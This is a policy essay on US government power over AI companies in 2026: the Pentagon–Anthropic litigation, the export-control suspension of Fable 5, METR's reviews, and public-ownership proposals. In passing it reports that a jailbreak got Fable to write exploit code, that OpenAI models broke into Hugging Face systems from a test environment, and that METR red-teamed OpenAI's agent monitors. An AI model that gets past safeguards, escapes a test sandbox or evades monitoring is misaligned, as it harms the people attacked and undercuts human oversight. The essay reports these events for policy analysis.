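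Intel is their best example. The government received its shares for $8.9 billion, and they were worth $42 billion in July 2026. A grant of the same amount would have brought no comparable return. Claims Journal's *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge* (2026) reported a sharp fall in the share price by November, so the July value is out of date, but the gain was so large that the government could lose a good part of it and still come out well ahead.

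One success does not show that the other deals will pay off, and the gain has to be weighed against the purpose of the grant. *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, argues that Congress offered grants to offset the higher cost of manufacturing in the United States, and that taking shares in exchange defeats this purpose. The Biden administration had feared that most chipmakers would refuse the money on such terms and keep building in Asia, but by 2025 Intel was in too much trouble to refuse so easily.

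The Biden administration had also arranged to share in profits without owning shares. Companies that received more than $150 million had to promise the government part of any returns well above their forecasts. Intel's deal removed that promise and the government's right to reclaim money it had already paid the company. The government gained a much larger claim on Intel's success but gave up most of its power to insist that the company build the factories.

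## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government had a stake in Intel but none in Anthropic when it tried to change the terms on which Anthropic sold AI models to the armed forces. Officials could still stop buying the company's products, press its other customers to drop it and threaten to force it to supply the government.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The fullest public record of the relationship is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of the two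 lawsuits that followed.

The armed forces used a special version of Claude on looser terms than ordinary customers get. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

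In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed a wider deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that legislators had not considered when they wrote existing law. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

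The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about residual control, which here means who decides whether to use AI in ways that are lawful only because nobody foresaw them. A contract for all lawful uses gives that decision to the customer, and Anthropic wanted to keep it for itself in two areas.

### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Another episode that month added to the Pentagon's distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Emil Michael, the senior official negotiating with him, still cited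 the episode as a reason to fear that the company might disable its software.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

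Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act by then.

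Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum in which Michael described Anthropic as hostile. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic filed its two lawsuits five days later.

### What the designations did

A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of sensitive computer systems, even when another contractor supplies them. Hegseth used two laws, which differ in how they define the risk and in which court reviews the decision.

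| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
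| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Neither law supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Under that ban, a company that made aircraft parts for the Air Force could not have used Claude even to answer emails from its civilian customers. The government's lawyers later conceded that the ban had no legal basis, but they would not agree to a court order against it.

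More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic forecast that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

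Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, suspended the measures challenged in it on 26 March. The government later argued that Anthropic's revenue had grown since then. Lin replied that growth after the suspension was poor evidence of what the measures would have done.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Defence contractors therefore could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for other work, and other federal agencies could keep working with Anthropic (MeriTalk).

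### The California ruling

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She cited the announcements, in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". She also noted that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public.

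The technical evidence also went against the government. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that a model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

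Lin held that Section 3252 was aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insisted on its terms. Hegseth had also skipped safeguards that Congress and his own department required. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The department's intelligence chief should have assessed the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while also negotiating the contract.

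Anthropic lost one of its main arguments, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. The company relied on the steel seizure case of 1952, but Lin decided it had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it wanted.

Lin thought the government's other actions contradicted its fears. Hegseth had considered calling Anthropic essential to defence days before he called it a risk. In April officials discussed using Mythos, a new Anthropic model for cybersecurity, and according to news reports the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. These actions only partly contradict the fears, since a useful product can also be risky to depend on if the supplier may withdraw it. But it is hard to see why officials would seek more software from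 a company they really suspected of planning sabotage.

On 3 September Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right about the designation under the 2018 law, which Lin had no power to review.

### The appeals ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that Anthropic shaped what Claude would do by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber".

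The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but it disagreed with her about the government's motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because the company had since put its case to Hegseth and he had rejected it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated a threat itself. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, also warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Pentagon could now use the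 law to pressure contractors.

Both courts were partly right about the technology. An installed model doesn't change, but armed forces that want up-to-date AI must keep accepting new models from the developer. That is true of every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than other models of its kind. The majority's definition could therefore cover the whole industry, which would leave the Pentagon largely free to choose which company to exclude.

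On 13 October Anthropic petitioned all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably grant the petition, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed smaller panels that sided with the government.

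### Whether the government could compel Anthropic to supply or retrain Claude

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether it would have worked. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues that this would have depended on what the government ordered. He later filed a brief supporting the company.

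The government could fairly safely have demanded priority access to the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold, since agencies already use the Act this way for software.

It is less clear whether the government could have demanded Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it offered nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government was ordering a new product. Commerce Department rules would normally have let Anthropic refuse on that ground, but the department could have overridden the refusal.

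Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government. The facts in Lin's ruling strengthen the government's case, because the limits existed only on paper and removing them would not have changed the model. However, presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The Supreme Court's demand for clear wording from Congress, which helped to defeat most of Trump's emergency tariffs, would also have counted against the government.

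An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Some agencies have also claimed that the government can use the Act to force companies to accept contracts for things they do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that.

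Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a judge in New York refused to support the FBI. The FBI relied on a much weaker law, so the comparison only partly helps Anthropic. The company could also argue that forced retraining would make it express values it rejects, but courts have not settled whether training a model is protected speech.

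Forced retraining would also have had a practical problem, because the Pentagon would have depended on engineers who objected to the work. Michael warned in his own memorandum that AI models can contain hidden flaws.

According to the undisputed account in Lin's ruling, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide the service without its restrictions, which would not necessarily have required changing the model. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, therefore overstate the threat when they describe it as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety features, and as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

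### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's supporters argue that an elected government should not need a supplier's permission to use a weapon or a computer program lawfully. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of having an essential supplier keep control over lawful military uses. A commander under attack could not wait for a call to a supplier, but Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to its limits.

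This is a good reason not to depend on Anthropic, and a democracy should be wary of letting a company's managers set military policy. But the company's "veto" was weak. The Pentagon had accepted the limits when it first bought Claude, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and Hegseth said that many other suppliers were available.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, saw the dispute as a test of whether an American company may set terms for its own products. In its view, punishing a supplier for its terms comes close to nationalisation without compensation or legal authority. That description fits the threatened order better than the designation. By compelling a contract, the order would have given the state part of an owner's power to decide what to sell and on what terms, although the government would presumably have paid. The designation gave the state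 no control over Claude, and Anthropic kept both limits.

The critics have a stronger case against Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. The ban had no legal basis, and because Anthropic has many customers among defence contractors, it could have made refusal ruinous for the company. A government that can impose such a ban can control a company without seizing it.

Any customer may also choose its suppliers, and this would have justified most of what the Pentagon needed. The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic, accepted Amodei's offer of help with the transition and bought another model. It could also reasonably tell contractors which software to keep out of the systems they build for it. But this freedom does not include punishing others for choosing differently.

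Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. It could decide when the armed forces may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and suppliers would have less reason to write their own limits. Such a law would not require the government to own any part of Anthropic.

### What shares would have changed

The state had strong leverage even without owning shares. By late February other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Anthropic held out despite the threats, probably in part because it had many customers outside government.

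A passive stake like the one in Intel would have made little difference. A golden share would have helped only if its terms covered military contracts, and the veto it carries can stop a decision more easily than it can force a company to sell something. With a controlling stake, the government could have replaced Amodei and dropped both limits without using either supply-chain law.

Government control of Anthropic would not by itself have made Claude safer. The government restricted access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, later in the year, but in this dispute it used its power to obtain the technology with fewer restrictions. If the same officials had held a majority of Anthropic's voting shares, they would presumably have wanted the same thing. Independent experts could have tested Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but no civilian regulator had the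 power to require such a test or to act on the result.

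## Government review of AI models before release

As of December 2026, the United States had no law requiring companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. But in June of that year the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for 18 days, even though it owned no share in the company. It used export law, which officials had previously applied to AI mainly to control chip sales.

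### Rules that companies already face

The European Union has the strictest general rules for frontier AI companies. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and tell the developer to withdraw it from the European market. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

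California's law, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires the state's approval before a release. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

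Long-standing federal consumer law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misdescribes its safeguards. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The law is less useful against a dangerous model that a company describes honestly.

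### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026 on reviewing new AI models, but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly received calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

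The order covers only models with advanced hacking and computer security abilities. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

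Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme with the developers. A company can use the scheme to ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order gives the testers no power to delay the model, even if they find something alarming. It also states that the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing.

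An article on the legal news site Mondaq argues that the scheme may be almost compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access to their models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave them a strong reason to think so.

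### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in software.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

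The order followed a report from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

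Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller and older models.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but outside experts supported its main point. In an open letter reported in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, security specialists accepted that the models could find vulnerabilities and write working attacks, but said other models could too. If they were right, withdrawing these two models did little to stop attackers, who could use others, and took a useful tool from people who repair software.

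The episode also shows the limits of testing before release. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but Amazon still found a way past them within days of the launch. A month of government access would probably not have caught every such flaw. A review can give a better idea of how serious the remaining flaws are if the testers agree in advance on what counts as serious. In June 2026 neither the industry nor the government had a common standard for this.

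### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular product. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

This letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain what military intelligence use it was meant to prevent.

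It is also doubtful whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner asks Fable a question. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic would probably be exporting the model's weights if it gave them to a foreign employee. But an ordinary user sees only the model's answers, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

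The government could argue that a foreign company can obtain much of a model's technology through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this argument is unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of its source code. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the answers themselves may be controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That theory would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than banning all foreign use.

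One company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted it a week later. Rozenshtein considered the order's legal basis at least plausible, unlike that of the supply-chain designation the Pentagon had imposed on Anthropic in March.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The government was therefore more willing to give known users the less protected version than to give the public the safer one. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

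Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to report serious flaws quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. Officials withdrew the licence requirement only after the company had made security promises of this kind, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

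The government therefore got more than it had asked for in its own voluntary order, four weeks after signing it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises officials for bypassing that order and using the "fastest and least answerable instrument" they had. The criticism is fair, because a company whose best products are offline can hardly refuse a request to cooperate. Officials also singled out a company that was suing the Pentagon, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. That does not prove a political motive, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

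Foreign customers, who had no part in the dispute, lost access without notice. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. A blog post on trade law, *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?*, argues that Europeans would trust an American AI company even less if the US government owned shares in it.

The episode is strong evidence that a government can stop a dangerous release without owning the company, but weaker evidence that this government could judge which releases were dangerous. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and of proportionate remedies. A licensing law could, for example, have given Anthropic a week to repair the filter while Fable stayed online, and reserved a shutdown for a flaw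 that gave attackers something new. Owning shares in Anthropic would not have given the government a standard for judging releases.

### What outside reviewers could find out

A regulator also needs to know what happens inside a company before the company releases a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI had believed was isolated. A review of finished products would not have covered that test.

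Some of the best evidence on what outsiders can learn comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and examines companies' safety claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's later reviews examined individual companies in more depth, on terms that varied considerably.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the narrowest access when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because its models were not yet capable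 enough to cause one. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

OpenAI let two outsiders examine much more closely the system it uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks on it from 21 July. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitoring settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff, according to Rein and Kaufman (2026) in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They found several new weaknesses, wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and published a shorter account in October. OpenAI says it has repaired all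 the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this, as Collins (2026) reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work and almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic has no veto over the METR staff's published risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

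METR's next reviews of Anthropic appeared on 5 November and drew on extensive private data. They dealt with AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models dangerous sooner than expected. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. With better access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

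Readers cannot check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and to publish its main conclusions. Much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to interpret it.

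These reviews undermine the claim that only an owner can see inside an AI company. The two reviewers at OpenAI learned more about its monitoring in three weeks than a government director would probably learn from board papers. But METR works by invitation, so a company that dislikes one review can refuse the next, and nobody has to act on what METR finds. A regulator with a legal right of entry would solve both problems, and could read trade secrets without publishing them. Neither a regulator nor an owner could remove the uncertainty about what the evidence means.

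### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Two days before the Fable order, Amodei had asked for compulsory tests by outside experts. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four dangers he wanted the tests to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also thought the government should be able to block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism.

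In November 2026 Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier AI companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, much as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

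The power over training is the most important difference from the June order, because it would apply before a dangerous model existed. It would also be the hardest power to use well, since regulators would have to use a model's design, its planned training and the abilities of earlier models to predict what it could do.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". There is some basis for this. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stricter AI regulation, writes that an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than no bill. Anthropic has also offered the government staff and computing power for its tests. Testers who rely on a company for both may come to share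 its view of which risks matter.

The charge is weaker against the main parts of the plan. A compulsory wait would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would give weaker competitors time to catch up. Industry influences the voluntary system too, as Sacks's reported part in delaying the May order shows. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by paying for the testers itself and leaving stricter state laws in place.

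### Whether each step leads to the next

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers put their most advanced models through a testing programme at the Energy Department before deploying them, and fine those that didn't comply at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options in case superintelligence seemed likely, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, contains the same phrase. The wording would not authorise a takeover.

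The Cairo Review treats the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning. It expects Washington to move from visibility to conditional permission to integration, and to consider a takeover only if these fail or a crisis occurs. Four things could speed this up: a model with alarming new abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, or a Chinese breakthrough.

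Events in 2026 offer some evidence of a move from visibility to permission. Within a month of the voluntary order, the government stopped one company's models and asked another company to limit its own. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

But fear of a particular ability explains the change in 2026 better than a gradual increase in what officials could see. The Fable order resulted from a warning by Amazon after the model's launch, not from the testing that American officials had helped to do before it. Visibility also does not always lead to further regulation. Biden's order on reporting safety tests had produced no licensing system when Trump revoked it in January 2025.

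Requiring a company to get permission for its releases does not naturally lead to integrating it into the state, because the two serve different purposes. A government withholds permission to keep a product from people who might misuse it, and integrates a company into its work because it wants to use the product itself. The Food and Drug Administration has approved medicines for decades without making drug companies part of the state. At Anthropic, integration came first, the reverse of the order predicted in The Cairo Review. Defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude from 2024, two years before the government restricted any of the company's releases.

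A government takeover is even further away. The Cairo Review gives good reasons why the US government would avoid one, including disputes over compensation, antitrust law and the constitution. Officials also gain less by buying a company if they can already block a release and get priority access to a model, so success at the earlier stages makes nationalisation less likely.

The essay also warns that every improvised use of government power over American models makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned. British and American government testers published a joint assessment of it within a week. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded in six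 or seven. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and neither government had the power to prevent it.

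## Proposals for public shareholdings in AI companies

The American government took Fable 5 offline for 18 days without owning a share in Anthropic, so public shareholdings would have to offer more than a way to stop a release. Supporters of these shareholdings want the public to share the money AI earns and have a say in how companies develop it. Of the three main proposals of 2026, only Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public much of a say.

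### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would require any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI to pay a tax in shares. The tax would cover developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold that the European Union uses for its strictest rules. It would also cover AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, and robots that use AI to work partly on their own. A maker of warehouse robots could therefore owe half its stock even if it builds no AI model that is considered dangerous.

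The companies would issue new shares to pay the tax. If a company with 100 shares issues 50 more to the government, the government owns 50 out of 150, or a third. The bill requires the government to hold half of all the shares after the tax, so the company must issue 100. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* makes the same calculation. Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but each share represents a two-hundredth of the company instead of a hundredth. A company that issued too few shares would owe 60 per cent.

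Bernie Sanders's Senate office calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also taxes every later issue of shares, including shares that employees receive as pay. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after paying the first tax, with half belonging to the public. It then sells $20 billion of new shares to investors and has to give the public an equal number. The company is then worth $220 billion, of which the public owns $110 billion and the new investors $20 billion. The earlier private shareholders have $90 billion left, so raising $20 billion has cost them $10 billion. This would be a heavy burden on an industry that constantly needs new money. It might slow AI development, which Sanders would like to be able to do, but any slowdown would affect safe and dangerous projects alike.

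The bill would give companies with other businesses 90 days to separate them from AI. Google's parent company would have to split its AI work from its search engine in that time, whereas the break-up of AT&T took nearly ten years from the start of the lawsuit. An AI company also could not be "held by" a company in any other business. The bill does not define "held", so it might force Amazon to sell its shares in Anthropic.

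### Who would vote the public's shares

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors for each company. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but the minority party would only have to be consulted on some of them. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have the same legal protection, but Trump dismissed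 one in 2025.

If the bill had been law in 2026, Trump would have appointed the commission from lists written by Republican leaders. Supporters of public ownership tend to assume that officials who share their aims would control the shares. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government with more power over the company might have used that power to remove limits on military use.

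### What 5 per cent and 50 per cent can block

A shareholder's power depends on company law as well as the size of the holding. The table is for a company whose shares all carry equal votes, under the ordinary rules of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered.

| Decision | Holder of 5% | Holder of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Merger or sale of the whole company | Cannot block | Can block |
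| Change to the company's charter | Cannot block | Can block |
| Election of directors | Has little influence | Can usually choose the winners |
| Replacement of the chief executive | Cannot force or block | Can act through the directors |
| Release of a new model | Cannot block | Can act through the directors |

A merger needs the votes of more than half the shares, so a holder of exactly half can block one. In an election for directors, the candidates with the most votes usually win. Some private shareholders always fail to vote, so a commission that cast all its votes could in principle fill every seat. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders asked only for the public to have equal representation on each board. The bill directs the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow.

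Some AI companies have special shares or other rights that let particular holders choose directors. OpenAI's non-profit foundation, for example, appoints the company's directors. The bill would give the public half of each class of shares, so the public and the other shareholders might deadlock where a class has the right to choose directors.

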